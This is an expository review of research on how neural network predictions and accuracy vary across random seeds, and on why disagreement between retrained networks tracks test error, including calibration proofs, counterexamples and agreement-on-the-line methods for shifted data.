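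$$\mathbb{E}[\text{Var}(\text{test accuracy})]=\frac{D}{2n}+\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)\text{Var}(\text{true accuracy}),$$

where D is now the expected disagreement on fresh examples.

Jordan's own formula uses test error instead of D, which is valid if the training procedure satisfies a form of calibration. Jordan checked it on 511 two-class tasks, formed by splitting the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups in every possible way. The predicted and observed spreads matched closely, with an R² of 0.996.

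Suppose two runs disagree on 10% of 10,000 examples in a two-class task. On each of those 1,000 examples, exactly one run is right. If neither run is better overall, these differences mostly cancel, and the number of examples they get right typically differs by about √1,000, or 32. That is 0.32 percentage points of accuracy. The standard deviation of a single run's accuracy is smaller, at √(0.10/20,000), or about 0.22 points.

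With more than two classes, two runs can give different wrong labels, which counts as disagreement but affects neither score, so D/(2n) is an upper limit on the coin-toss variance. Bhojanapalli and colleagues' ImageNet networks disagreed on 15.2% of 50,000 pictures, which puts the upper limit on the standard deviation at 0.12 points. The observed standard deviation was 0.11 points, about what one would expect if the networks were equally good but made partly different mistakes. Equally good runs can therefore disagree often, and stable accuracy is little evidence that individual predictions are stable.

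Someone who cares only about average accuracy on data similar to the training data can usually ignore the seed once training is long enough. If they repeated the training and kept the run with the highest test score, its lead over the other runs would be mostly due to chance.

The seed still matters to anyone affected by a single decision, such as the bank's applicant. For the first of Jordan's two pictures, one network would be right and the other wrong in about 46% of pairs of runs. Retraining can change even correct predictions. In the ImageNet experiment by Bhojanapalli and colleagues, the disagreement rate was 5.9% on correctly classified pictures and 44.8% on misclassified ones.

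### When the runs really differ in quality

With some training procedures, some runs do produce better networks than others. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT, a pretrained language model, 1,000 times each to recognise whether two sentences are paraphrases. For the smaller model, the standard deviation across runs was 0.80 points in test-set accuracy but only 0.21 in true accuracy. For BERT-Large, it was 2.24 in test-set accuracy and 2.08 in true accuracy, so most of the variation came from real differences between the networks. Choosing the best of several runs can therefore improve BERT-Large, but would improve the smaller model very little.

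Networks that are equally accurate on one kind of data can differ in accuracy on another. Jordan tested the thousand ImageNet networks on ImageNet-Sketch, which contains drawings instead of photographs. The estimated standard deviation in true accuracy rose from 0.034 to 0.257 points. It was about 0.18 on two other test sets that differed from the training data, and 0.071 on a new set of photographs that resembled the original data. *Sometimes I am a Tree* also reports inconsistent behaviour between runs on data unlike the training data, even at the end of training.

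Jordan mentions a possible explanation from an analysis of logistic regression, a simple linear classifier. Without pretraining, its predictions on inputs outside the range of the training data depend more on the starting weights. The ImageNet results are consistent with this, but Jordan did not establish the cause.

The learning rate also affects real differences between runs. Jordan trained 1,000 networks for 64 epochs on CIFAR-10 at each power-of-two learning rate from 2⁻¹⁰ to 2². A rate of 0.5 gave the highest average accuracy and the lowest variance. At 1.0, the standard deviation of test accuracy rose only from 0.148 to 0.168 points, but the estimated variance in true accuracy increased fivefold. From this preliminary experiment on one dataset, Jordan conjectures that the best learning rate is generally the highest one that doesn't cause substantial real differences between runs.

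Training procedures with the same average accuracy can differ in how much their runs vary. In Jordan's experiments, removing 80% of the training data and removing all data augmentation, including random crops, each reduced average accuracy to about 87.5%, but the runs without augmentation had 3.5 times as much variance as the runs with less data.

### Repeated training of language models

Pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text, takes a lot of computation to repeat, so most of the evidence comes from small models. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) collects 50 such runs, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Changing the seed changed both the initial parameters and which examples went into each batch.

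Models trained from different seeds had mostly similar accuracy on multiple-choice tests, but their answers were much less consistent. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was about 0.5 at the end of training. If four answers were equally common, two models with that kappa would disagree on roughly 37% of questions. Kappa had been higher, at about 0.7, around step 1,000 of 143,000, when the models were only beginning to give non-random answers. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that the models all chose the same wrong default answer at first, in which case training reduced their agreement while making them more accurate.

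Two of the ten largest models had sudden spikes in their training loss and finished with unusually low accuracy. They were the only runs, of any size or seed, that met the paper's criterion for an outlier.

*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared models from the same collection, using five seeds for each model size. At successive points in training, it measured the average KL divergence between the models' probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word). This estimates inconsistency as Johnson and Zhang define it. The models first became more alike as they learned how common each token was. Between about steps 256 and 2,000, they diverged sharply as they began to use context, although their predictions kept improving on average.

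After that, the larger models slowly became more alike again, while the smallest ended about as far apart as they had begun. The average also hides differences between words. Models with different seeds became fairly consistent in predicting common words and function words such as "the", but on rare tokens they were further apart at the end than before training. Larger models might agree more, but 410 million parameters is too small to show whether the trend continues in today's leading systems.

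One might expect fine-tuning to be more stable because it starts from shared pretrained weights. Kwok and colleagues found that pretrained networks were orders of magnitude less sensitive to small changes than randomly initialised ones. But the difference varied greatly between tasks, and more pretraining sometimes made language models less stable.

The fine-tuning runs of Zhou and colleagues, with five seeds per task, varied just as widely. On a sentiment task, pairs of runs agreed on 98.1% of examples. On one version of a task about whether one sentence follows from another, they agreed on only 71.8%, and accuracy had a standard deviation of 18 points. Independent errors can't explain that standard deviation, because with 28% disagreement they would produce one of less than three points, even on a test set of only 200 questions. Some runs probably failed to learn the task properly. Agreement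 tended to be higher on tasks with more training data, but the correlation was only 0.41.

The seed can also affect a model's internal workings and its safety. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (Chen, Le and colleagues, 2026) compared which internal features were active together in a 1.7-billion-parameter model before and after fine-tuning. The distance between two copies fine-tuned with different seeds was more than half the distance between either copy and the original model. This comparison doesn't show how often the copies would give different answers.

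*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) measured behaviour directly and found that fine-tuning made the models more harmful in every case, but by an amount that depended on the seed. In the most extreme case, a one-billion-parameter Llama model trained with the same data and settings had a harmfulness score of either 0.73 or 0.82, depending on the seed. A developer who tested only one run could therefore correctly conclude that fine-tuning had increased harmfulness but misjudge by how much.

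## Why disagreement is often close to test error

For many training procedures, two networks with error rate e disagree at a rate close to e, so their disagreement-error ratio (DER) is about 1. The disagreement rate could be anywhere from 0 to 2e.

### Networks trained on separate data

Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, drew two disjoint training sets of equal size from the same data, trained one classifier on each until it made almost no training errors, and compared the two on the test set. The share of test examples on which they agreed roughly equalled either one's accuracy, a result the paper calls the Agreement Property. It held approximately for an 18-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (similar pictures in 100 classes), even when small training sets made the classifiers weak. The property isn't specific to neural networks, since it also held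 for kernel methods and for decision trees on 92 smaller tasks.

The closeness of disagreement to test error is surprising for two reasons. The first is that two classifiers, each right half the time on a task with ten classes, agree on about half the examples. If their errors were independent and spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, they would agree on only 28%: 25% where both are right and about 3% where both pick the same wrong class. If similar classifiers made similar mistakes, they would agree on much more than half. The second reason is that agreement estimates accuracy without using labels, even though accuracy is defined by them.

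Nakkiran and Bansal see the property as one case of a wider pattern. In another experiment, they sorted CIFAR-10 into animals and objects, relabelled 30% of the training cats as objects, and trained a network to fit these labels exactly. The network then labelled roughly 30% of the test cats as objects. Labelling every cat an animal would have been the best strategy, but the network's labels resembled random draws from those it had seen on cats. If a network's label for a new picture resembles a random draw from the true labels of similar pictures, then a second network's labels can substitute for the true ones, and the first network should agree with the second about as often as it agrees with the true labels.

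This describes the pattern more than it explains it. Nakkiran and Bansal proved the Agreement Property only for a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example, and only under extra assumptions. They did not identify the mechanism.

### The same data with different seeds

Jiang and colleagues found that the networks don't need separate training data. This is a stronger result, because one would expect two networks that learned from the same examples to share more mistakes and therefore to disagree less. They compared pairs of networks in four settings:

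- AllDiff: different data and different starting weights.
- DiffData: different data, but the same starting weights.
- DiffInit: the same data in the same order, but different starting weights.
- DiffOrder: the same data and starting weights, but a different order.

Their main experiments used an 18-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). They varied the network's width, the learning rate, the batch size, the penalty on large weights and whether they used data augmentation. For each combination of settings, they trained a pair of networks until each fitted all its training examples, then plotted the first network's test error against the pair's disagreement.

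Test error was typically between 0.9 and 1 times the disagreement rate when the two networks were trained on different data, and between 1 and 1.3 times when they were trained on the same data. On CIFAR-10, a straight line fitted to test error against disagreement had an R² between 0.94 and 0.998, depending on the setting. Kendall's τ, which measures how well disagreement ranks the networks by error, was between 0.81 and 0.95.

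These statistics make the method look slightly better than it is, because data augmentation changes the error a great deal and so widens the range of errors in the plot. Among networks that all used augmentation, or all did without it, R² in the DiffOrder setting was only about 0.73. That is still a respectable fit, since the remaining hyperparameters changed the error only mildly. A good fit also doesn't show that disagreement equals error, because disagreement that was always half the error would lie on a perfect line too. The actual values of disagreement and error matter more, and the table gives their averages over 100 networks per setting, each trained on 10,000 examples.

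| Setting | CIFAR-10 error | CIFAR-10 disagreement | DER | CIFAR-100 error | CIFAR-100 disagreement | DER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllDiff | 33.6% | 34.8% | 1.04 | 67.9% | 69.5% | 1.02 |
| DiffData | 34.1% | 35.4% | 1.04 | 68.2% | 69.8% | 1.02 |
| DiffInit | 33.7% | 30.7% | 0.91 | 68.1% | 59.5% | 0.87 |
| DiffOrder | 33.5% | 30.2% | 0.90 | 67.9% | 58.8% | 0.87 |

Disagreement slightly overestimated test error when the networks were trained on separate data. When they shared training data, it underestimated the error by about a tenth on CIFAR-10 and an eighth on CIFAR-100. Sharing data therefore makes networks agree more, but the effect is small. Given only the error rates on CIFAR-10, disagreement could have been anywhere from 0 to 67%.

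Runs with different starting weights but the same data order (the DiffInit setting) disagree by almost the same amount as runs with different data orders. This fits Summers and Dinneen's finding that any small difference sets off the same instability. It also counts against a more specific explanation that Jiang and colleagues considered for the effect of order. In that explanation, runs with different orders begin as if they had separate training sets, because they see different examples in their first steps, and those steps might decide which minimum they reach.

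### Why easy and hard examples don't explain it

The simplest explanation would be that test examples are either easy or hard. Every network would classify the easy ones correctly and choose at random among the K classes on the hard ones. On a hard example, a network would be wrong with probability (K−1)/K and would disagree with another network with the same probability. On an easy example, both probabilities would be zero, so expected error and disagreement would be equal on every example.

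Nakkiran and Bansal tested this explanation with 100 networks, each trained on 5,000 randomly chosen CIFAR-10 pictures. The proportion of networks that classified a test picture correctly varied across the whole range from picture to picture. If the explanation were right, either all the networks or about one in ten would have classified each picture correctly. Jiang and colleagues found the same variation in their own networks.

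Examples vary in difficulty, and error need not equal disagreement on each one. For a kernel classifier trained on 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, Nakkiran and Bansal found that accuracy and agreement differed by only 0.8 percentage points over the whole test set, but the absolute difference on individual pictures averaged 13.3 points. The classifiers disagreed more often than they erred on some pictures and less often on others, and these differences almost cancelled out.

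Disagreement and error need not match on individual examples, as a task with two classes shows. If 70% of networks label a picture correctly, the error rate on it is 30%, but two random networks differ with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 42%. If only 30% label it correctly, the error rate is 70%, but disagreement is still 42% because it doesn't depend on which label is true. Disagreement therefore equals error over a test set only if its excess on pictures the majority labels correctly cancels its shortfall on pictures the majority gets wrong.

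### Calibrated votes make the two rates equal

Jiang and colleagues proved that calibration produces this balance. Imagine all the networks that a training procedure could produce, and give each of them one vote on every example. Let

$$\tilde h_k(x)=\Pr_h[h(x)=k]$$

be the share of votes for class k on example x. This ensemble of votes has class-wise calibration if, for every class k and every share q,

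$$P\big(Y=k \mid \tilde h_k(X)=q\big)=q,$$

where Y is the true label. To take an example of Jordan's, if between 30% and 40% of networks call each picture in some group a cat, then between 30% and 40% of the group really are cats. Researchers more often study the calibration of the probabilities that a network outputs, and only for its top class. Here the votes are plain labels and the condition covers every class.

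Suppose a task has two classes and, for each of 1,000 pictures, 70% of the networks choose class 0. If the votes are calibrated, 700 of the pictures belong to class 0 and 300 to class 1. On average, a network gets 30% of the 700 wrong and 70% of the 300 wrong, which is 210 + 210 = 420 errors. Two networks differ on each picture with probability 42%, so on average they also disagree on 420 pictures.

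The general proof for two classes follows the same steps, starting with all the examples on which a share q of the networks votes for class 0.

1. On each of them, two independent networks differ with probability 2q(1−q).
2. By calibration, a share q of these examples belongs to class 0. On them, a network errs with probability 1−q.
3. The remaining share, 1−q, belongs to class 1, where a network errs with probability q.
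4. The error rate is therefore q(1−q) + (1−q)q = 2q(1−q), the same as the disagreement rate.

Since the two rates are equal at every value of q, they are equal over the whole test distribution. Jiang and colleagues call this equality of expected disagreement and expected test error the Generalisation Disagreement Equality (GDE). The theorem applies to any type of classifier and any source of randomness, provided the votes are calibrated on the test data. The test data don't have to resemble the training data, but votes often aren't calibrated on unfamiliar data.

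The same calculation shows what happens when calibration fails. Suppose that only 600 of the 1,000 pictures belong to class 0. The average network now makes 180 + 280 = 460 errors, while expected disagreement stays at 420. More generally, if the true share of class 0 is r, then

$$\text{error}-\text{disagreement}=(2q-1)(q-r).$$

Disagreement is lower than test error when the votes are overconfident, meaning that the majority label's share of the votes exceeds its chance of being correct. Disagreement was lower in the experiments with shared data, probably because networks trained on the same examples vote more unanimously than their accuracy justifies.

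Gaps of opposite sign can also cancel, so the GDE can hold without calibration. In Jiang and colleagues' example, 10% of networks vote for class 0 on half of the examples and 20% on the other half, so expected disagreement is 25%. If class 0 makes up 10% of the first half and 20% of the second, the votes are calibrated and the error is 25%. The error is also 25% if class 0 makes up 25% of the first half and none of the second, although the votes are then not calibrated.

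### More classes and imperfect calibration

With more than two classes, the GDE follows from a weaker condition, class-aggregated calibration. This condition applies to all pairs of an example and a class. Among the pairs in which the class received a share q of the votes, the class should be the true one in a fraction q.

Individual classes can be miscalibrated as long as their deviations cancel out at each confidence level q. This matters in practice because Jiang and colleagues found that single classes were noticeably miscalibrated, while the pooled figures were much closer to perfect calibration.

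The class-aggregated calibration error (CACE) adds up the remaining deviations. In its formula, the first sum covers the pairs in which the class is the true one, and the second covers all the pairs:

$$\text{CACE}=\int_0^1\Big|\sum_k P(Y=k,\tilde h_k(X)=q)-q\sum_k P(\tilde h_k(X)=q)\Big|\,dq.$$

Jiang and colleagues proved that the gap between expected disagreement and expected test error is never larger than CACE. They estimated CACE by grouping vote shares into ten equal intervals and comparing the average share in each interval with the fraction of correct pairs.

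On CIFAR-10, the gap between disagreement and test error was 1.2 points in the AllDiff setting, where CACE was 0.044, and 3.3 points in DiffOrder, where CACE was 0.101. On CIFAR-100, the gap was 1.6 points in AllDiff, where CACE was 0.130, and 9.1 points in DiffOrder, where CACE was 0.393. On each dataset, the setting with worse calibration had the larger gap, which supports the theory. However, the bound is weak, because CACE was between three and nine times the actual gap. A CACE of 0.393 guarantees only that disagreement is within about 39 points of the test error.

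### Disagreement as the ensemble's own estimate of its error

Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, gave a much shorter proof. Pick a random test example and look up two numbers:

- S is the share of votes for the true label.
- T is the share of votes for the label that a randomly chosen network gives.

A random network is right with probability S, so the average of S is the expected accuracy. A second network agrees with the first with probability T, so the average of T is the expected agreement. The probability that S equals q is the sum over classes k of P(Y=k, h̃ₖ(X)=q), and the probability that T equals q is q times the sum over k of P(h̃ₖ(X)=q). Class-aggregated calibration makes these two probabilities equal for every q. S and T then have the same distribution, so expected accuracy equals expected agreement.

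The bound follows almost as quickly. In this notation, CACE is the total difference between the two distributions, ∫|p_S(q) − p_T(q)|dq, and the gap between the averages is |∫q(p_S(q) − p_T(q))dq|. Since q is at most 1, the gap can't exceed CACE. Kirsch and Gal also deduce that CACE is at most 2, however many classes there are, whereas Jiang and colleagues had allowed it to be as large as the number of classes. The gap is in fact at most half of CACE, because both distributions integrate to 1, so replacing q with q − ½ doesn't change the gap, and |q − ½| is at most ½.

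The short proof shows that the theorem has little to do with retraining. One minus the average of T is the error rate that the ensemble would have if its vote shares were the true probabilities of the labels. Kirsch and Gal call this the predicted error. A single network also has a predicted error, which is how often two labels drawn at random from its output probabilities differ. In one of their examples, class A is correct 70% of the time but the model gives it a probability of 20%. Labels drawn from the model are wrong 62% of the time, while its predicted error is only 32%. The GDE holds whenever predicted and actual error match on average, and calibration is a strong assumption that guarantees this.

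### The charge of circularity

Kirsch and Gal's main objection is that using disagreement to estimate test error without labels is circular. The theorem guarantees a good estimate only if the votes are calibrated on the data in question, and checking this requires labels for those data, which could be used to measure the test error directly.

The alternative is to assume that calibration carries over from one dataset to another. Kirsch and Gal tested this with 25 networks trained on CIFAR-10. They evaluated the networks on the CIFAR-10 test set and on CINIC-10, which adds shrunken ImageNet pictures of the same classes. Calibration was worse on CINIC-10. On both test sets, it also got worse as they included examples on which the networks disagreed more, so it was least reliable where a warning of high error would be most useful.

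Yet on these same data the gap between disagreement and test error levelled off, and error rose almost linearly with disagreement. This relationship was more regular than the calibration measures would suggest, and Kirsch and Gal conclude that those measures don't explain it. *ODP-Bench* (2025), a comparison of methods for predicting performance on unfamiliar data, gives similar evidence. Agreement ranked performance better on RxRx1, a set of microscope images (rank correlation 0.979), than on ImageNet-R, an altered version of ImageNet (0.926), although CACE was much higher on RxRx1. However, a good ranking doesn't require the GDE to hold, because the estimates can all be wrong and still be in the right order.

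After reading a draft of Kirsch and Gal's note, Jiang and colleagues added a caveat to the final version of their paper that concedes the note's main point. They have no theory of when calibration holds, and they accept that having to verify it with labels would defeat the purpose. They reply that one can apparently take calibration for granted on test data from the same source as the training data.

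That reply is reasonable but rests on experience with similar networks and datasets. If a team has found that its training procedure gives calibrated votes on labelled data, it can use disagreement to compare small changes to the procedure without labelling more data. It can't use disagreement to detect a calibration failure, because the disagreement rate doesn't depend on the true labels.

### Why one pair is enough

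The theorem concerns the average over all pairs of runs, but Jiang and colleagues plotted single pairs and still found points close to the diagonal. Calibration doesn't explain this, because ensembles of two networks are poorly calibrated. A class can only receive none, half or all of the votes, and CACE for such small ensembles was between 0.42 and 0.46 on CIFAR-10.

A single pair of networks can estimate test error because different pairs disagree at nearly the same rate. On CIFAR-10, the standard deviation of the disagreement rate was between 1.5 and 2.2 percentage points, about the same as that of the test error. Averaging over more pairs gives a closer estimate. In the DiffInit setting without augmentation, the disagreement of a single pair differed from the test error by 11.2% of their average, while the mean of four pairs differed by 3.4%. Averaging hardly improved the correlation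 with test error, so one pair is nearly as good as four for ranking hyperparameters.

Jiang and colleagues offer a partial explanation for the small spread. Suppose the GDE holds and no pair disagrees on more than κ times the sum of its two error rates, where κ lies between ½ and 1. Then

$$\text{Var}(D)\le 2\kappa^2\,\text{Var}(\text{test error})+(4\kappa^2-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\text{test error}]^2.$$

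At κ = ½ the second term disappears, and disagreement varies even less than test error. But κ = ½ requires that no pair ever disagrees more than its average error rate, and the bound grows quickly as κ rises above ½. With κ = 0.6 and an error of 33.6%, the bound allows a standard deviation of about 22 points, more than ten times the observed value.

Jordan's finding that fully trained networks make nearly independent errors on different pictures may be part of the answer. If the errors are nearly independent, a pair's disagreements on different pictures should be too. The pair's disagreement rate would then be an average over 10,000 nearly independent events, with a standard deviation of less than half a percentage point. The observed spread was at least three times as large, so pairs in these experiments must also have differed in some way that affected many pictures at once. Jordan's result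 covers standard training on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and it doesn't explain why the errors are independent.

### What calibration implies for the spread of scores

For equally good runs on a two-class task with n test examples, the variance of test accuracy is about D/(2n). If the votes are calibrated, the expected disagreement D equals the expected test error, which gives Jordan's formula:

$$\text{Var}(\text{test accuracy})\approx\frac{\text{err}}{2n}.$$

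For a procedure with 5% error and 10,000 test examples, the standard deviation between runs should be about 0.16 percentage points. The common shortcut of assuming that every example is equally likely to be wrong gives 0.22 points, which is too high because the many examples in a typical test set that almost every run gets right add almost nothing to the variance.

Jordan proves that, for k classes and n test examples, calibration implies an expected variance in test error of at least err/(nk), where err is the average test error. A calibrated training procedure that makes errors therefore can't be expected to give the same test score every time. The fully trained CIFAR-10 networks had an error of 5.58%, so their standard deviation should be at least 0.075 percentage points, and it was 0.149.

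### Later explanations

Calibration would explain why disagreement is close to test error, but this leaves open why the votes of retrained networks should be calibrated. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* adds that this line of work doesn't give conditions under which separately trained models will agree. The GDE links disagreement to error, but it would hold whether both were 5% or both were 50%.

*It's an Alignment, Not a Trade-off* (Chen, Lukasik and colleagues, 2023) relates the GDE to bias and variance. For one example, squared bias is the squared distance between the networks' average output and the true label, written as 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. Variance is the average squared distance between each network's output and that average. If each output is a vote for one class, the variance on an example equals its expected disagreement, and squared bias plus variance equals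 twice its expected error. The GDE therefore holds exactly when squared bias and variance, each averaged over examples, are equal.

Chen, Lukasik and colleagues measured squared bias and variance from output probabilities. On correctly classified examples, the logarithm of variance rose almost linearly with the logarithm of squared bias, with an R² of at least 0.977 in four combinations of network and dataset. Very small networks didn't show this pattern. On misclassified examples, squared bias was larger than variance, so their averages over all examples can match only if variance is larger on the correctly classified ones.

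They prove, again assuming that each network's probabilities are well calibrated, that squared bias and variance are approximately equal. They also derive a relation between the two from neural collapse, the tendency of large networks late in training to represent all examples of a class in nearly the same way. This argument doesn't need calibration, but it only restricts the ratio of squared bias to variance to a range too wide to explain a close match between disagreement and error.

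In *On the Joint Interaction of Models, Data, and Features*, Jiang, Baek and Kolter (2023) dropped the assumption of calibration and examined which features different networks learn. They trained 20 networks, each on a random selection of 45,000 CIFAR-10 images, and defined each network's features as the 50 main directions in which the activity of its last hidden layer varies. They treated strongly correlated features in different networks as the same feature, which left 680 distinct features.

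A few of these features occurred in many pictures, while most were rare. More networks learned the features that occurred in more pictures. Pictures with few features tended to be typical members of their class, and the networks classified them with more confidence. Pictures with many features more often showed unusual objects or odd viewpoints. Networks that shared more features also tended to share more errors.

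Jiang, Baek and Kolter built a simplified model from these observations. Each example has either a few common features or many rare ones, and each network learns features in proportion to their frequency. Nearly all networks therefore learn the features of a typical example and classify it correctly, while the prediction on an unusual example depends on which rare features a network happened to learn. The feature frequencies determine both expected accuracy and expected agreement, and in the model the GDE holds for feature distributions like those in natural images.

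This model gives a concrete reason why networks trained on the same data still disagree. Its weakness is that it assumes how networks learn features instead of deriving this from the training process. But it can be tested, because it implies that whether the GDE holds depends on the data as well as the training procedure. The model correctly predicted how merging classes and changing the data distribution affect the GDE, and Jiang, Baek and Kolter used it to construct natural datasets on which the equality fails.

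## Where disagreement misjudges test error

Disagreement misjudges test error when the runs' votes are miscalibrated and the deviations from calibration don't cancel out. With two classes, if a share q of the runs votes for class 0 on each example in a group, and a fraction r of those examples belongs to class 0, then error on the group exceeds disagreement by (2q − 1)(q − r). Disagreement can therefore be much lower than error when the votes are overconfident.

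Suppose that 90% of runs predict class 0 for each of 1,000 pictures, but only 700 of the pictures belong to that class. Two runs disagree on average on 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%, of the pictures. The average run gets 10% of the 700 wrong and 90% of the other 300, which makes 70 + 270 = 340 errors, or 34%. In this example, disagreement underestimates test error by almost half.

Disagreement can also overestimate test error. If 60% of runs predict class 0 for every picture, the rest predict class 1, and 90% of the pictures belong to class 0, then disagreement is 48% and error is 42%. Disagreement can never exceed twice the error, but it can be zero at any level of error.

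### Errors that every run makes

If every run gives a picture the same wrong label, the picture adds to the test error but not to the disagreement. In the extreme case, training always produces the same constant classifier. For example, networks that labeled every CIFAR-10 picture a cat would be wrong 90% of the time and never disagree. Van der Wal and colleagues suspected that barely trained language models share a default answer, which would be a milder case.

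For any two networks, let C be the share of examples to which both give the same wrong label, and W the share to which they give different wrong labels. If D is their disagreement rate, their average error is

$$e=\frac{D}{2}+C+\frac{W}{2}.$$

An example that only one network gets right adds one disagreement but only half an error to the average. An example in C adds a whole error and no disagreement. Since W can't exceed D, C is at least e − D. In a two-class task W is zero, so disagreement equals error only if the two networks share exactly half of their errors. The GDE therefore requires a particular amount of shared error, which isn't necessarily small.

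Unlabelled data can't show how large C is, because the true label of every example on which the networks agree could be different without changing their predictions. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) proves a version of this for two models that judge whether claims are true. Without labels, no upper limit below 100% can be guaranteed for the risk that a claim both models accept is false.

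Retrained networks can all make the same error, even on familiar data. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained 50 networks for each combination of five medical imaging datasets and four architectures. The 50 networks differed only in the random starting weights of their last layer. The share of images on which they disagreed ranged from 1.2% to 50% across the combinations. On some other images, all 50 gave the same wrong diagnosis, so a doctor who compared their answers would have had no warning. A larger version of one architecture made fewer of these unanimous errors on two of the datasets, where it was also more accurate.

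Jiang and colleagues also found an exception on familiar data. Fully connected networks trained on all of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, deviated more from the GDE than networks trained on only 2,000 of them.

### When the test data change

Calibration is less reliable on data unlike the training data, as Kirsch and Gal found when they tested their CIFAR-10 networks on CINIC-10. They started with the 50,000 CINIC-10 pictures that caused the least disagreement and added about 10,000 more at each step. Calibration got worse, but the gap between error and disagreement levelled off. A shortage of highly disputed pictures doesn't explain why the gap levelled off, since each step added so many pictures.

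Calibration declined in the same way for ImageNet networks, and for networks fine-tuned on photographs and tested on paintings, cartoons and sketches. Averaging the networks' output probabilities instead of counting their votes improved calibration but did not stop the decline.

The gap between disagreement and test error can level off at a nonzero value. On CINIC-10, test error was nearly linear in disagreement, but with an offset. Disagreement could therefore still be useful to someone who knew the offset, but measuring the offset normally requires labels.

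The gap can also be much larger. Jiang and colleagues tested the GDE on PACS, a dataset with the same seven classes in four styles: photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. They trained pairs of 50-layer networks on one style, starting from weights pretrained on ImageNet, and tested them on all four. The networks in each pair had the same training data but different starting weights in the last layer, data order and random augmentation. The table shows seven of the twelve combinations with different training and test styles, and the class-aggregated calibration error (CACE) for each.

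| Trained on | Tested on | Test error | Disagreement | CACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Sketches | 71.8% | 25.0% | 0.85 |
| Photographs | Cartoons | 67.2% | 21.0% | 1.07 |
| Sketches | Photographs | 52.0% | 29.1% | 0.52 |
| Sketches | Art | 51.9% | 41.4% | 0.43 |
| Art | Sketches | 38.7% | 36.4% | 0.24 |
| Cartoons | Art | 25.6% | 25.3% | 0.11 |
| Cartoons | Photographs | 13.6% | 13.3% | 0.06 |

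Jiang and colleagues count the first three rows as failures and the other nine combinations as approximate successes, which overstates how well disagreement matched test error on sketches and art. Disagreement was lower than test error in eleven of the twelve combinations.

Disagreement can severely underestimate test error. Networks trained on photographs got two-thirds of the cartoons wrong but disagreed on only a fifth of them. Since C is at least e − D, a pair of these networks gave the same wrong label to at least 46% of the cartoons on average. Networks trained on cartoons and tested on art disagreed more, even though their error on art was less than half as high. Ranking the datasets by disagreement would therefore have put them in the wrong order.

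CACE was high in the failed cases, as the theory predicts, but it overstated the gap between disagreement and test error in the milder ones. In the art-to-sketches case, CACE was 0.24, which allows a gap of up to 24 points under Jiang and colleagues' bound, but the actual gap was 2.3 points.

### Agreement-on-the-line

*Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) gives a way to correct disagreement's estimate of test error on shifted data without labels for that data. It builds on accuracy-on-the-line, an earlier observation by Miller and colleagues that if one plots many networks' accuracy on familiar data against their accuracy on shifted data, the points often lie close to a straight line. One can use this line to estimate a network's accuracy on the shifted data from its accuracy on the familiar data, but fitting it requires labels for both.

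Baek and colleagues plotted the agreement between pairs of networks in the same way. When the accuracies lay on a line, so did the agreements, and the two lines had nearly the same slope and intercept. Agreement needs no labels, so the agreement line can stand in for the accuracy line. The simpler of their two methods works as follows:

1. Measure each network's accuracy on labelled data from the familiar source.
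2. Measure the agreement of each pair of networks on the familiar data and on the unlabelled shifted data.
3. Fit a straight line to these pairs of agreement rates, and check that the points lie close to it.
4. Put each network's familiar accuracy into the equation of the line to estimate its shifted accuracy.

In symbols, the assumption is that the same a and b satisfy both

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{Acc}_{\text{shifted}})=a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{Acc}_{\text{familiar}})+b$$

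and the corresponding equation for agreement. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. It stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, which makes the points lie straighter.

For CIFAR-10 pictures with artificial fog, for example, the agreement line had a slope of 0.870 and an intercept of −0.239. It therefore predicts about 88.3% accuracy in fog for a network with 95% accuracy on ordinary pictures. The accuracy line, which requires labels to fit, predicts 87.4%.

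The method assumes only that agreement and accuracy change in the same way between datasets, so it can use networks of different architectures, whose agreement generally doesn't equal their accuracy. A more elaborate version, which Baek and colleagues call ALine-D, also uses each network's agreement with the others on the shifted data. It needs at least three networks, which can be checkpoints from a single training run. With checkpoints saved during CIFAR-10 training, the estimates for CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected test set, were off by 2.2 points on average.

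The main alternative to disagreement is to estimate error from confidence. Average thresholded confidence (Garg and colleagues, 2022) sets a confidence threshold on labelled familiar data so that the share of predictions below it equals the error rate there. It then estimates the error rate on new data as the share of predictions below the same threshold. This needs only one network, but Kirsch and Gal point out that it also gets worse as the shift grows, because the threshold depends on the familiar data. Like disagreement, it can miss errors, because it counts a confident mistake as a correct answer.

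Baek and colleagues compared these methods on hundreds of networks. The table lists the average error of the estimated accuracy, in percentage points, and the R² of the agreement line.

| Shifted data | R² | Plain disagreement | ALine-D | Confidence threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.997 | 5.98 | 1.11 | 1.21 |
| CIFAR-10 in fog | 0.996 | 3.47 | 1.45 | 1.78 |
| ImageNetV2, a new ImageNet test set | 0.993 | 6.70 | 2.06 | 1.14 |
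| Satellite images | 0.995 | 8.99 | 1.30 | 1.53 |
| Wildlife cameras | 0.424 | 7.35 | 4.95 | 12.12 |
| Cancer tissue | 0.226 | 6.79 | 5.47 | 11.93 |

Plain disagreement was off by 3 to 9 points, though these networks had many architectures, which makes this a harder test than retraining a single one. Where the agreement rates fell on a line, ALine-D and the confidence threshold were about equally good on average, although the threshold did badly for networks with low accuracy. The clearer advantage of ALine-D is that users can check without any labels whether the agreement rates fall on a line. On the wildlife and cancer images they visibly did not, so a user would have known not to trust the estimate.

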